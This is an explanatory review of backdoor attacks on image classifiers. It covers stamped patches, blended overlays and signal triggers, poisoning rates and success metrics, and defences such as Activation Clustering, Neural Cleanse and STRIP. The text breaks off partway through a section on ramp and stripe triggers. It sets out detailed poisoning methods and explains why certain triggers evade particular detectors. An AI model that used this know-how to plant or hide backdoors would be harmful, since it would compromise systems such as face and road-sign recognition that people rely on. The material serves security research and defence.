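# Trigger design for backdoors in image classifiers

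## What is a backdoor trigger and how is it judged?

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9, types of road sign, or people's names. Most current classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights. Training adjusts those weights until the network's answers match the labels on many example images.

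A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a classifier, usually by tampering with its training. The classifier still works normally on ordinary images, but it gives an answer the attacker chose whenever an image carries a particular visual signal, called the trigger. A trigger can be a few bright pixels in a corner, a slight warp of the whole image or a pair of sunglasses on a face. Research on backdoors in deep networks began with *BadNets*, in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted them in classifiers of handwritten digits and road signs.

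### The definition

Write f for the classifier. Given an image x, the network computes a probability for every class, and f(x) is the class with the highest one. Let y be the correct class of x, let t be the target label (the class the attacker wants), and let T be the function that inserts the trigger. An ideal backdoor meets two conditions:

- f(x) = y for clean images
- f(T(x)) = t for images that carry the trigger

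No real model meets either condition on every image. Even a classifier without a backdoor makes mistakes, so in practice the first condition means that the backdoored model is about as accurate on clean images as an untampered one.

The trigger function T can make almost any change to an image x. A stamped patch overwrites the pixels in one small area, while a faint overlay mixes x with a second picture. In *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write the function as T(x; τ), where τ holds the settings, such as the position of a patch, the strength of a blend, or the parameters of a second network that draws a new pattern for each image. When the trigger is a real object, T stands for a change to the scene before the photograph is taken. Gu and colleagues' looser definition fits this case well, because it counts any secret property that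 an input image either has or lacks as a trigger.

We can see why backdoors are possible by imagining two networks side by side. The first classifies the image, the second only detects the trigger, and a final layer overrides the classifier whenever the detector fires. An attacker usually cannot add a second network because the user has fixed the architecture, so the weights of the single network must do both jobs. Training on poisoned samples (images that the attacker has altered to teach the network the trigger) is a way to find such weights.

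A trigger is different from an adversarial example, the other well-known way to fool a classifier. To make an adversarial example, an attacker takes an untampered model and computes a small change to the input that makes the model misclassify it. Gu and colleagues describe these inputs as bugs in non-malicious models. The attacker can exploit only the weaknesses the model already has, and often has to compute a new change for each image. A backdoor attacker creates the weakness and can therefore pick whatever change is most convenient, such as a sticker on a stop sign, as *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) points out. This requires some influence over training, so *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) calls adversarial examples inference-time attacks and backdoors training-time attacks.

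*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2022) describes attackers who compute one adversarial perturbation that works across many images and then use it as a backdoor trigger. Even so, making networks immune to adversarial examples would probably not protect them from backdoors. Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain possible because neural networks are meant to respond to particular properties of their inputs.

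### What the attacker controls

Some attackers can alter only the training data. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the attacker can alter part of the training set but knows nothing about the network's structure, the training schedule or the loss function (the measure of error that training minimises). Once the model is running, the attacker can only submit images to it. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) assumes that the attacker knows the architecture and the training algorithm, but the user still does the training. An attacker of either kind could realistically post poisoned images online and wait for someone to collect them.

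Other attackers run the training themselves. Gu and colleagues imagine a user who sends a network design and a dataset to an outside company and gets weights back. The company may add images, change the learning rate or set weights by hand. The user's only safeguard is to measure accuracy on a validation set that the company has never seen, and a good backdoor does not change that accuracy.

Which triggers are feasible depends on whether the attacker controls training or only the data. An attacker who controls training can add a term to the loss function, or train a trigger-drawing network jointly with the classifier, and can therefore use triggers that a model would learn poorly through ordinary training. An attacker with access only to the data needs a trigger that a model will learn through ordinary training from a limited number of images, and a defender may inspect those images. *Quiet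 Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) compares ten attacks. Five need only data, four need control of training, and one edits the weights of a finished model. Two of the attacks that control training use very faint triggers, a geometric warp and a reduction in the number of colour levels. On CIFAR-10, the study used a minimum poisoning rate (the poisoned share of the training set) of 2% for these two and 0.3% for the other poisoning attacks, because models learned the faint triggers poorly from fewer examples.

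A backdoor depends on the labels of the altered pictures as well as their pixels. A dirty-label attacker adds the trigger to a picture of a dog and labels it "airplane". Nothing else in the picture supports that label, so linking the trigger to "airplane" is the easiest way to reduce the training error. However, anyone who compares the pictures with their labels can spot the mismatch.

A clean-label attacker adds the trigger to images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged. The poisoned images pass a check of their labels, but the attack is much harder to carry out. Guo and colleagues explain that the network can classify a poisoned airplane correctly from its wings and fuselage, without using the trigger. Clean-label attackers therefore use stronger patterns or first disturb the features that make the airplane recognisable. They also can't poison more images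 than the target class contains. Each class in CIFAR-100 makes up 1% of the data, so Tajalli and colleagues had to run their clean-label attacks at poisoning rates of 0.7% or less, while their dirty-label attacks went up to 5%.

Most experiments use all-to-one attacks, in which the trigger sends images of every class to a single target label. In an all-to-all attack, the target depends on the true class. Chen and colleagues, for instance, poisoned a digit classifier so that it classified each triggered digit as the next one up, and 9 as 0. In a source-specific attack, the trigger has to work on only one class, such as stop signs that the attacker wants the model to classify as speed limits.

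### Datasets and success rates

A handful of image collections recur throughout this research.

- MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits in ten classes.
- CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of animals and vehicles, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes; CIFAR-100 has the same format and 100 classes.
- GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, contains photographs of road signs in 43 classes.
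- ImageNet is a very large collection of photographs from which researchers usually cut a subset. Li and colleagues used 200 classes with 100,000 training images at 224 by 224 pixels, and Tajalli and colleagues used a ten-class subset called Imagenette.
- Face sets treat each person as a class. Liu and colleagues took 1,283 people with 100 images each from the YouTube Aligned Face dataset, and Li and colleagues took 100 people from MS-Celeb-1M.

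CIFAR-10, for example, has 50,000 training images (5,000 per class) and 10,000 test images (1,000 per class). If the target label is "airplane" and the poisoning rate is 5%, the attacker alters 2,500 training images. In a dirty-label attack where all of them come from the other nine classes, the airplane class grows to 7,500 images, a third of which carry the trigger. In a clean-label attack, the attacker has to alter half of the real airplanes.

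After training, the tester measures benign accuracy and the attack success rate (ASR). Benign accuracy is the share of the 10,000 untouched test images that the backdoored model classifies correctly. To measure the ASR, the tester sets aside the 1,000 airplane images, adds the trigger to the other 9,000 and calculates the share that the model labels "airplane". If it labels 8,910 of them "airplane", the ASR is 99%.

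Excluding the airplanes matters because the model would label most of them "airplane" even without the trigger. If they were included, a trigger that did nothing would still score close to 10%, and a true ASR of 50% would come out near 55%. Guo and colleagues exclude the target class in their definition, while Abbasi and colleagues' formula uses the whole test set. The choice makes little difference when the ASR is near 100%, but it can distort comparisons between weak attacks.

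Poisoning rates also need careful reading, because they can be a share of one label or of the whole training set. Tran and colleagues planted a working backdoor in CIFAR-10 with 250 poisoned images, which they describe as 5% of the chosen label and which make up about 0.5% of the whole training set.

Tajalli and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10 and got 94.7% accuracy without poisoning. In a successful attack with a faint overlay as the trigger and a 5% poisoning rate, benign accuracy was 94.3% and the attack success rate (ASR) was 99.8%. A result from a single training run can be misleading, though. When the team retrained four of the attacks from different random starting points, ASR varied by less than half a percentage point for three of them but ranged from 63.6% to 99.8% for the warping attack.

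### How much the trigger changes the image

Claims that a trigger is invisible usually rest on numbers that compare x with T(x). Let d be the list of differences between the two images, with one entry per pixel and colour channel, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 such entries. Six measures are common:

- L1 is the sum of the absolute differences.
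- L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared differences.
- L-infinity is the single largest absolute difference.
- PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is 10 × log₁₀(1/MSE), where MSE is the mean of the squared differences. The unit is the decibel (dB), and a higher value means a closer match.
- SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the images window by window on average brightness, contrast and the way pixel values vary together. Identical images score 1.
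- LPIPS, learned perceptual image patch similarity, passes both images through a separate pretrained network and measures the distance between the internal features. Identical images score 0.

A mean squared error of 0.008 gives a PSNR of about 21 dB, because 1/0.008 = 125 and ten times the base-10 logarithm of 125 is about 21. The root-mean-square change per entry is √0.008, or about 0.09, which is 23 steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale. Tajalli and colleagues measured almost exactly this PSNR for the overlay trigger on CIFAR-10. Their colour-reduction trigger reached 40.5 dB, which corresponds to a mean squared error about ninety times smaller.

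The measures can rank the same triggers in opposite orders. In the same tests, a stamped patch had an L1 distance of 13.2, compared with 230 for the overlay, because the patch leaves most of the image unchanged. By L-infinity, the patch was the larger change, at 0.81 against 0.19, because it drastically changes the few pixels it covers. L1 and L2 also grow with the size of the image. The overlay's L1 distance rose from 230 on CIFAR-10 to 1,620 on 80-by-80-pixel Imagenette pictures, although its PSNR barely changed.

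The scores also depend on which image the researcher measured, because some attackers train with a weak trigger and use a stronger one at test time. For Narcissus, a clean-label attack, Tajalli and colleagues found a PSNR of 24.2 dB on the poisoned training images and 14.9 dB on the triggered test images. All six numbers only roughly estimate what a person would notice, and a trigger can score well on all of them while leaving obvious traces in the model's internal features or weights.

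### The defences and what they need from the trigger

Six defences appear often in tests of new triggers. Some need the training set, some need the trained model, and others need little more than the input image and a few clean images.

Activation Clustering, by Chen and colleagues, groups the training images by label, records the outputs of the network's last hidden layer for each image, and splits each group into two clusters. A clean class tends to split into roughly equal halves, while a poisoned class splits into a large clean cluster and a small poisoned one, which the defender can remove before retraining. The method works only if poisoned images are a minority of the class and the network processes them in a detectably different way from clean images. With conspicuous triggers, more than 99% of the poisoned images fell into a separate cluster. Guo and colleagues cite later work in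 which a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 made the clusters less distinct.

Spectral Signatures, from Tran and colleagues, also works label by label. It finds the direction along which the images' internal features vary most, scores each image by its squared distance from the class average along that direction, and discards the highest-scoring images before retraining. The method assumes that the trigger shifts the features of all poisoned images in the same way, which *SCRUB-FL* (2026) describes as introducing a shared, consistent feature.

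Tran and colleagues' guarantee requires the squared distance between the clean and poisoned feature averages to be at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned fraction of the class and σ² bounds the variance of the features. In the dirty-label example above, where ε is one third, that is 18σ². At ε = 5% it is 120σ², so an attacker who poisons fewer images is harder to catch unless the trigger shifts the features more. Poisoned images can also fail to produce the required shift. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports a test of the defence on poisoned images whose features were close to those of the target class. Even with the threshold set to flag 135 images where 100 were poisoned, the defence caught none of the poisoned images for most pairs of classes.

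Neural Cleanse starts from a trained model and a set of clean images. For each class, it searches for the smallest pattern that pushes images of all other classes into that class, and it reports a backdoor if one class needs an abnormally small pattern. It therefore relies on the trigger being small and working unchanged on any image. The search is also slow when there are many classes. Guo and colleagues give a figure of 5.2 hours for a face model with 1,286 classes.

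Fine-Pruning, a defense by Liu and colleagues, deletes the neurons that respond least to clean images until accuracy begins to fall, then briefly retrains the model on clean data. Pruning works if the trigger relies on neurons that stay dormant on clean images. On a face classifier with sunglasses as the trigger, pruning alone cut the attack success rate from 99% to 0%. Liu and colleagues added the retraining step because they also built an attack that defeats pruning by forcing clean and triggered images to share neurons.

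*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) tests one picture at a time while the model is in use. It blends the incoming picture with a series of random clean ones and measures the entropy of the predictions, or how much they vary. Predictions for a clean picture vary widely, but a digit 8 with a trigger for "7" is classified as 7 whatever it is blended with, and that consistency reveals the trigger. The test works only if the trigger overrides any image content and survives the blending.

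Defences that use saliency maps compute which regions of a picture contributed most to the prediction. SentiNet, the best-known example, cuts out the suspicious region, pastes it onto clean images and raises an alarm if most of them change class. It works only if the trigger is compact, has recognisable edges and is still effective on other images.

Li and colleagues argue that the success of such defences depends mostly on the trigger being the same in every image. They were promoting their own attack, which uses a different trigger for each image, but for Neural Cleanse, STRIP and SentiNet the argument follows directly from how the methods work. It is weaker for pruning, where they say only that a fixed pattern is probably simple enough for a few separate neurons to encode. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures compare the network's internal features instead of looking for a common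 pattern in the pixels, so they could still catch a trigger that varies from image to image if the network turns all its versions into the same feature.

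## How does a small stamped patch take over a classifier?

The stamped patch is the oldest and simplest trigger. The attacker picks a small picture, such as a white square, and pastes it over part of an image, usually a corner. As a formula:

T(x) = (1 − m)x + mp

Here p is an image that holds the patch, and m is the mask, a grid with one number per pixel. The multiplication runs pixel by pixel. Where m is 0, the formula returns the original pixel, and where m is 1, it returns the patch pixel. Values in between give a semi-transparent patch.

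A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels. For a 3×3 patch, the mask contains nine ones and 1,015 zeros, so the patch changes 0.9% of the pixels. If the patch is white and the corner beneath it is mid-grey, each of the 27 colour values (nine pixels in three channels) rises by 0.5. The L1 distance is then 13.5 and the PSNR is about 26.6 dB.

### Why training finds the patch so easily

In a dirty-label attack, the patch looks identical in every poisoned image and always comes with the label "airplane", whereas real airplanes vary in shape, colour and angle. Each poisoned image therefore pushes the weights that respond to the patch in the same direction. Clean images rarely contain the patch, so these changes barely affect how the network classifies them.

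The structure of the network also helps. Most of the classifiers in this research are convolutional networks, whose layers slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. A filter gives a high output where the pixels beneath it match its weights. Filters in the first layers normally learn to detect edges and spots of colour, and a small square with hard edges is just as easy to detect. Later layers then only have to connect that output to the target label.

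Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, studied this effect in a model simple enough to solve exactly. They took two classes of random data points, moved a fraction π of one class by a distance α in a fixed direction, and gave the moved points the other class's label. They compared a linear classifier with a neuron that also has a squared term, β(u·x)²/2, where u is a direction in the data.

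On clean data, β is zero. Poisoning gives it a size proportional to πα², which turns the squared term into a trigger detector. On a triggered input, (u·x)² is roughly proportional to α², so the detector shifts the output by an amount proportional to πα⁴, whereas the linear classifier's output shifts only in proportion to πα². If the attacker poisons one-hundredth as many samples, the linear classifier needs a trigger 10 times as strong to keep the same attack success rate, but the neuron needs one only about 3.2 times as strong. Benign accuracy changes only by a term of order π², which is tiny when π is small.

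On data modelled on the MNIST digits 3 and 8, with 1% of one class poisoned, the ASR was 97% with the squared term and 15% without it. These results support the mechanism but do not predict how a patch will perform in a real network. The trigger in the tests was a shift along the direction in which the images vary most, and the theory sets u to the best direction instead of letting training find it.

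Patches may have a further advantage when they cover pixels that vary little across the training images. A bright pixel in a corner that is always dark is an extreme case. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) proved, for a simple linear model, that a trigger of a given strength works best along the directions in which the training images vary least, because the classifier has little other information there to outweigh the trigger. They saw the same pattern in a ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes. The formulas of Seddik and Seddik also imply this result, although their commentary states the opposite.

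Making the patch more conspicuous in training helps the attack only up to a point. Flynn and colleagues stamped a 2×2 corner patch on 5% of the training images and varied its strength, while keeping the test patch the same. As the training patch got stronger, the attack success rate (ASR) rose and then fell. Their explanation is that very strong triggers make the poisoned images so easy to classify that training soon stops adjusting the weights that respond to the patch.

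### BadNets on digits and road signs

Gu and colleagues first tested patches on MNIST, using either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner. They checked that this corner is dark in every clean digit, so that no clean image could activate the backdoor. They then copied a random share of the training images, added the trigger to the copies, relabelled them and trained an ordinary small convolutional network on the enlarged set. In some runs, to make training converge, they had to adjust the step size and batch size, which an attacker who supplies only data could not do.

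They used the single pixel to run all 90 attacks that turn one digit into another. In each attack, at most 0.09% of triggered images failed to receive the attacker's label. The error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points above the untampered network's 0.5%, and in some attacks it was slightly lower.

The all-to-all attack requires more of the network, which must still recognize the digit when the trigger is present, but the average error on triggered images was only 0.56%.

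Adding more triggered images to the training set lowered the error on triggered digits and raised it on clean ones, but the attack already worked when triggered images made up 10% of the set. Other patch attacks have needed far fewer. In *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, Qiao, Yang and Li (2019) stamped 3×3 patches on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and reached an average attack success rate of 98.7%.

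The road-sign experiment was closer to real use. The system first located each sign in a photograph taken from a car and then classified it as a stop sign, a speed limit or a warning. Gu and colleagues used a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower as triggers. Each was about the size of a Post-it note and sat at the bottom of the sign. They scaled the triggers to the signs but could not tilt them to match the viewing angle.

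| Network | Benign accuracy, all signs | Benign accuracy, speed limits | Triggered stop signs classified as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untampered | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

All three triggers worked on more than 90% of stop signs. With the bomb trigger, though, accuracy on real speed-limit signs fell by 12 percentage points. The overall averages obscure this drop, but a user who checked each class separately would probably notice it.

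In a second version of the attack, the yellow square made the network choose a random wrong class, and accuracy on signs with the sticker fell to 1.3%. The same stickers reduced the untampered network's accuracy from 90% to 82%. The sticker itself therefore causes some of the drop, but the backdoor causes most of it.

The team also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence, although the triggers in its training images were all digitally pasted squares. The 95% is the network's confidence on this one photograph, so it doesn't measure how often the attack works.

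### How networks encode a patch

Gu and colleagues plotted the 16 first-layer filters of their all-to-all digit networks, and some appeared to be dedicated to the trigger. They found no such filters in the road-sign networks. They suspected that these networks detect the sticker over several layers because it appears at many sizes and angles. In the last convolutional layer of the road-sign networks, they found three groups of neurons that were active only when the sticker was present.

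A further experiment suggests that these neurons cause the backdoor behavior. It simulated a user who downloads the US road-sign network and retrains only its final layers to classify Swedish signs. The convolutional layers, including the neurons that detect the sticker, stay unchanged. The adapted network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly but only 61.6% of signs with the sticker. A network adapted from an untampered model correctly classified 72.7% of clean signs and 70.2% of signs with the sticker.

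The team then multiplied the weights feeding the three groups of neurons by 20 before the user retrained the model. This strengthened the attack, lowering accuracy on signs with the sticker further, to 45.1%, but it also lowered accuracy on clean signs to 68.3%.

### Patches designed to excite a neuron

A BadNets attacker chooses any picture and lets training build a detector for it. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, reversed the order. They chose a neuron that a finished network already had and designed a patch to excite it. Their attacker downloads a published model, has none of its training data, and republishes an altered version. The attack has five steps:

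1. Choose the outline of the patch, such as a square or the shape of the Apple logo. This sets the mask m.
2. Choose a neuron in one of the middle layers. The best candidate is the one whose incoming weights have the largest total absolute size, because weakly connected neurons are hard to excite.
3. Fill the outline with random pixels and adjust them by gradient descent to minimise (v − fₙ(x))², where fₙ(x) is the neuron's output and v is a high target value. Multiplying the gradient by m confines the changes to the outline.
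4. Create substitute training images. For a face-recognition model, the attacker starts from an average face and adjusts it until the model confidently assigns it to a given person, then repeats this for every person.
5. Retrain only the layers after the chosen neuron. The substitute images keep their own labels, and stamped copies of them get the target label.

On a face-recognition network, the third step raised the chosen neuron's output from 0 to 107. A patch shaped like the Apple logo then had an ASR of 95.5% on faces from the model's original dataset and 100% on faces from another dataset. Benign accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points.

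Liu, Ma and colleagues argue that an arbitrary logo works poorly in this setting because it affects many neurons slightly and none strongly. The attacker would have to enlarge many weights to turn that weak signal into the target label, which disrupts the model's normal behaviour. When they found neurons that responded to a given logo and strengthened those neurons' connections, benign accuracy was 65% and the attack success rate was only 64%.

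A comparison of two neurons supports this. Optimising a patch for a randomly chosen neuron left the neuron's output at 0, so the patch was little better than an arbitrary one. Its attack success rate on faces from the original dataset was 47.4%, compared with 91.6% for the patch optimised for a well-connected neuron. Benign accuracy was also lower, at 57.3% compared with 71.7%.

The attacker could skip the inner neurons and optimise the patch to excite the target label's output directly. This works badly because there are no layers after the output to retrain. The attack success rate on the original dataset was 18.7%, compared with 100% for a patch optimised to excite an inner neuron.

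An optimised patch is most useful to an attacker who lacks the training data. BadNets achieved high success rates with arbitrary pictures as patches, but it had real labelled images to train on. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of data poisoning, credits optimised patches with reducing the training data needed to plant the trigger. However, the optimisation determines the patch's colours, so the attacker cannot control them, and they tend to look less natural than those of a real logo.

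The face tests also show how much a patch depends on being compact and visible:

- **Size:** Patches covering 4%, 7% and 10% of the image had ASRs of 71.5%, 98.8% and 100% on the original dataset.
- **Transparency:** The ASR fell from 98.8% for an opaque patch to 86.8% at 30% transparency and 36.2% at 70%.
- **Shape:** A thin watermark stretched across the whole face reached only 59.1%, compared with 86.8% for a square. Some layers of the network keep only the strongest response in each region, so much of a thin, scattered signal disappears on the way through.

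### Why patches are easy to find

The properties that make a patch easy to learn also make it easy to find. The same patch appears in every poisoned image, so a person who looks through the training set may spot it, as *Wild Patterns Reloaded* notes. Saliency maps rely on the patch being compact, STRIP relies on it overriding the rest of the picture, and pruning relies on neurons that may respond only to it.

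A fixed patch can be fragile as well as conspicuous. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) showed in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* that the attack is vulnerable when the trigger in a test image differs from the one used in training, such as by appearing in a different position.

Small size matters most for defences that search for the trigger in a trained model, as *Neural Cleanse* does. Qiao and colleagues tested such a search on 51 backdoored CIFAR-10 models, each with a different black-and-white 3×3 patch. These 51 patterns represent all 512 possible ones if rotations, reflections and colour inversions count as the same pattern. The patches the search found for the true target label had an average ASR above 94.3%, while those for the other classes stayed below 5.8%. However, the defender had an advantage because the search started with the correct patch size.

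### Different patterns, same backdoor

A search can find a patch that works but differs from the attacker's. Qiao and colleagues ran their search repeatedly on the same model and got widely different patches, many with a higher attack success rate than the original. Training had made the network respond to a whole range of patches. A model trained with a checkerboard patch, for example, also responded to the inverted checkerboard and to patterns in between.

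This makes a backdoor harder to remove. A common repair is to stamp a recovered patch on images, label them correctly and retrain the model on them. When the team used a single recovered patch, the original trigger's ASR after the repair ranged from 2.4% to 51.4%. When they used patches sampled from the whole range, it was at most 5.9% at their best setting.

In *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) showed that an outsider can exploit the same effect without knowing the original trigger or having the training data. They combined the backdoored network with a noise-removing model and averaged its answers over many noisy copies of each image. Large adversarial changes computed against this smoothed system tend to contain visible blotches of colour related to the trigger. A person then makes a new 30×30 patch by cropping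 a suspicious region or copying its colour.

On a two-class ImageNet task, the best new patch had an attack success rate of 98.8%, compared with 91.6% for the original. On a five-class task, the rates were 89.2% and 72.6%. The test sets had only 50 and 200 images, respectively. When applied to classifiers without a backdoor, the same method produced patches that caused few errors, so the new patches seem to exploit the backdoor rather than a weakness that all classifiers share.

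Abad, Franch and colleagues extended the idea to recent defences and other kinds of trigger in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026). They argue that alternative triggers are unavoidable because a network compresses its input. Their ResNet-18 reduces the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image to 512 internal features, so many different pixel changes can shift those features in the same way.

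This shift, called the "backdoor direction", is the difference between the average features of clean images and those of the same images with the trigger. Moving the features of clean images along this direction raised the average probability of the target label from about 7% to nearly 100%. The paper's attack adjusts the pixels of each image over 200 small steps to make the network predict the target label and to move the features along the backdoor direction. In the main tests, no colour value could change by more than 32 on the 0 to 255 scale.

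The study covered CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, two network architectures and four backdoor attacks, including a white 3×3 corner patch. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and 10% poisoning, the original patch had an attack success rate (ASR) of 97.3% and the alternative triggers 99.8%. The study then tested two repair methods: BAN, which retrains the network while disturbing its neurons, and NAD, which retrains it to match the attention maps of a clean network. BAN cut the original patch's ASR to 11.7%, close to the 10% expected by chance, but the alternative triggers still reached 80.9%. NAD cut the rates to 8.9% for the original patch and 63.4% for the alternative triggers.

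These results are weaker evidence than they appear, because ordinary adversarial weakness could explain much of the success that remained after the repairs. The method computes a new alternative trigger for each image, so an attacker can't reuse one as a patch. That makes these triggers very similar to adversarial examples, which also work on networks without a backdoor. A standard adversarial attack that made no use of the backdoor direction reached 99.9% on the same kind of model before any repair. Abad and colleagues tested clean networks only with the original triggers, not with their own attack.

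They respond that their method follows the backdoor direction. But that direction leads towards features the network associates with the target label, so an ordinary adversarial example aimed at the same label could follow it too. Running the attack on clean networks would help tell the two explanations apart. For now, the best evidence that removing one trigger can leave the backdoor working comes from Qiao and colleagues, whose triggers were reusable patches.

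Alternative triggers make detection easier because a defender can expose a backdoor with any pattern that activates it. In a user study by Sun and colleagues, five participants with a computer science background used the smoothing method to judge whether classifiers contained a patch backdoor, and were right 89% of the time. Five others who had only saliency maps of clean images were right 52% of the time, which is close to chance.

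## Can a faint pattern spread over the whole image do the same job?

It can, although in many published attacks the pattern that activates the backdoor at test time is stronger than the one in the training images. The simplest way to spread a trigger over a whole image is to blend the image with a second picture p of the same size:

T(x) = (1 − α)x + αp

Blending uses the patch formula with the mask set to α at every pixel. Suppose a pixel has the value 100 on the 0 to 255 scale, the matching pixel in p has the value 220, and α is 0.2. The blended value is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 220 = 124, which is 24 steps brighter. A pixel already at 220 would not change, and one at 250 would darken by 6 steps. The change therefore depends on the image, even though p is always the same.

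### Why faint changes add up

A network can detect a faint pattern by combining evidence from many pixels. For example, one colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, and a pattern might raise half of them by 10 steps and lower the other half by 10. A simple detector adds the values at the raised positions and subtracts those at the lowered ones. The pattern then increases the total by 10 for each pixel, or 10,240 overall.

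The picture itself also changes the total, but its contributions partly cancel out. If pixels varied independently with a standard deviation of 60 steps, the total would vary by about 60 × √1,024 = 1,920. The pattern's shift is about five times that. For comparison, a white 3×3 patch on a mid-grey corner changes nine pixels by about 127 steps each. The sum of those nine pixels shifts by 1,143, about six times its standard deviation of 180. By this measure, the two triggers are almost equally easy to detect.

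Real pixels are not independent, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. A smooth pattern can pass for ordinary light and shade, while one that alternates quickly stands out. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, expressed this as a score for any pattern δ added at strength s:

score = (s²/2) δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

Σ is the covariance matrix of natural images, which describes how much each pixel varies and how pairs of pixels vary together. Its inverse gives the most weight to directions in which images vary least, the same directions that favoured the attacker in Flynn and colleagues' linear model. Yang and colleagues assumed that images are smooth and that each pixel depends directly only on its four nearest neighbours. Under that assumption, the score grows with the squared differences between neighbouring pixels of the pattern, so the best pattern is a checkerboard that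 switches between lighter and darker at every pixel.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 by adding different patterns to 20 images of the target class, with the labels left correct and no colour value changed by more than 10 steps:

| Pattern | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Random values between −10 and +10 | 0.6% |
| Random choice of −10 or +10 at each pixel | 4.2% |
| Checkerboard of 2×2 blocks | 33.9% |
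| Horizontal stripes, one pixel wide | 58.4% |
| Vertical stripes, one pixel wide | 84.0% |
| Checkerboard of single pixels | 95.7% |

The random ±10 pattern and the single-pixel checkerboard change each pixel by the same amount, so the size of the change cannot explain the gap in their attack success rates. The score explains only part of it. About half of all neighbouring pairs differ in the random ±10 pattern, the stripes and the 2×2 blocks, so these three have similar scores, well below the checkerboard's, but their attack success rates range from 4% to 84%.

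Regularity probably accounts for much of the remaining difference. A single convolutional filter can pick up a repeating pattern anywhere in the image, while a random pattern looks different at each position.

A pattern optimised for the measured covariance of CIFAR-10 images had an ASR of 10.2% when its three colour channels could vary separately, but 93.5% when they had to change together. So a pattern can be statistically unusual and still be hard for a network to learn.

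### Blending on a face recogniser

Random noise works as a trigger when the attacker can use wrong labels and a stronger pattern. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) introduced blending soon after BadNets. Guo and colleagues describe blending as part of a move towards less visible triggers and fewer poisoned images.

The attack targeted DeepID, a nine-layer face-recognition network trained on about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. The attacker knew nothing about the network or its training images and could only add new images labeled as the target person. The overlay p was either a Hello Kitty cartoon or a fixed grid of random noise. An attack counted as successful only if the network assigned the target label a probability above 85%.

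| Overlay | α in training | Poisoned images | ASR at test α = 0.1 | ASR at test α = 0.2 | ASR at test α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 115 | 37.3% | 83.0% | – |
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 577 | 93.0% | 99.9% | – |
| Noise | 0.1 | 115 | 3.4% | 38.5% | 68.9% |
| Noise | 0.1 | 1,154 | 44.9% | 95.6% | 100% |
| Noise | 0.2 | 115 | 1.8% | 53.7% | 97.4% |
| Noise | 0.2 | 1,154 | 14.2% | 93.2% | 100% |

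The ASR rose with the number of poisoned images and with α at test time. A higher α in training did not always raise it. With 1,154 noise images, training at 0.1 made the network far more responsive to faint test patterns than training at 0.2 did, probably because a network trained only on the stronger pattern can fit its training data without learning to respond to a weak one.

The paper's best-known result, an ASR above 90% with around 50 poisoned images, comes from glasses drawn onto 57 faces, not from these overlays. The team also tried the glasses as a physical object. Covering the whole image took 115 poisoned images, about 0.02% of the training data. But the dataset has fewer than 470 images per person on average, so 115 extra images would make up about a fifth of a typical target's images.

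Benign accuracy was 97.8% without poisoning and stayed above 97% with up to 577 poisoned images. With 1,154 poisoned images, it fell to 95.6% in the worst case. Overlays other than the attacker's never activated the backdoor in the tests.

Chen, Liu and colleagues also attacked VGG-Face, a network whose first 37 layers were pretrained on clean faces. Only the last layer learned from the poisoned data. This pretraining made the cartoon overlay harder to plant, requiring 1,154 poisoned images for an ASR of 92.7%, but made the noise overlay easier, requiring 11 for 99.9%.

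### Ramps, stripes and reflections

An attacker can also add a simple mathematical signal v to the image, so that T(x) = x + v. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, proposed two such signals, and later papers call the attack SIG. In the formulas, i is the row, j is the column, m is the number of columns and Δ is the strength:

- Ramp: v(i, j) = jΔ/m
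- Stripes: v(i, j) = Δ sin(2πjf/m)

The ramp brightens the image gradually from left to right. With Δ = 30 on a 28-column MNIST digit, the first column gains about 1 step, the middle gains 15 and the last gains 30. The sine wave adds soft vertical stripes, and f is the number of light-dark cycles across the image. With f = 6 on a 32-column road sign, each cycle is about five pixels wide.

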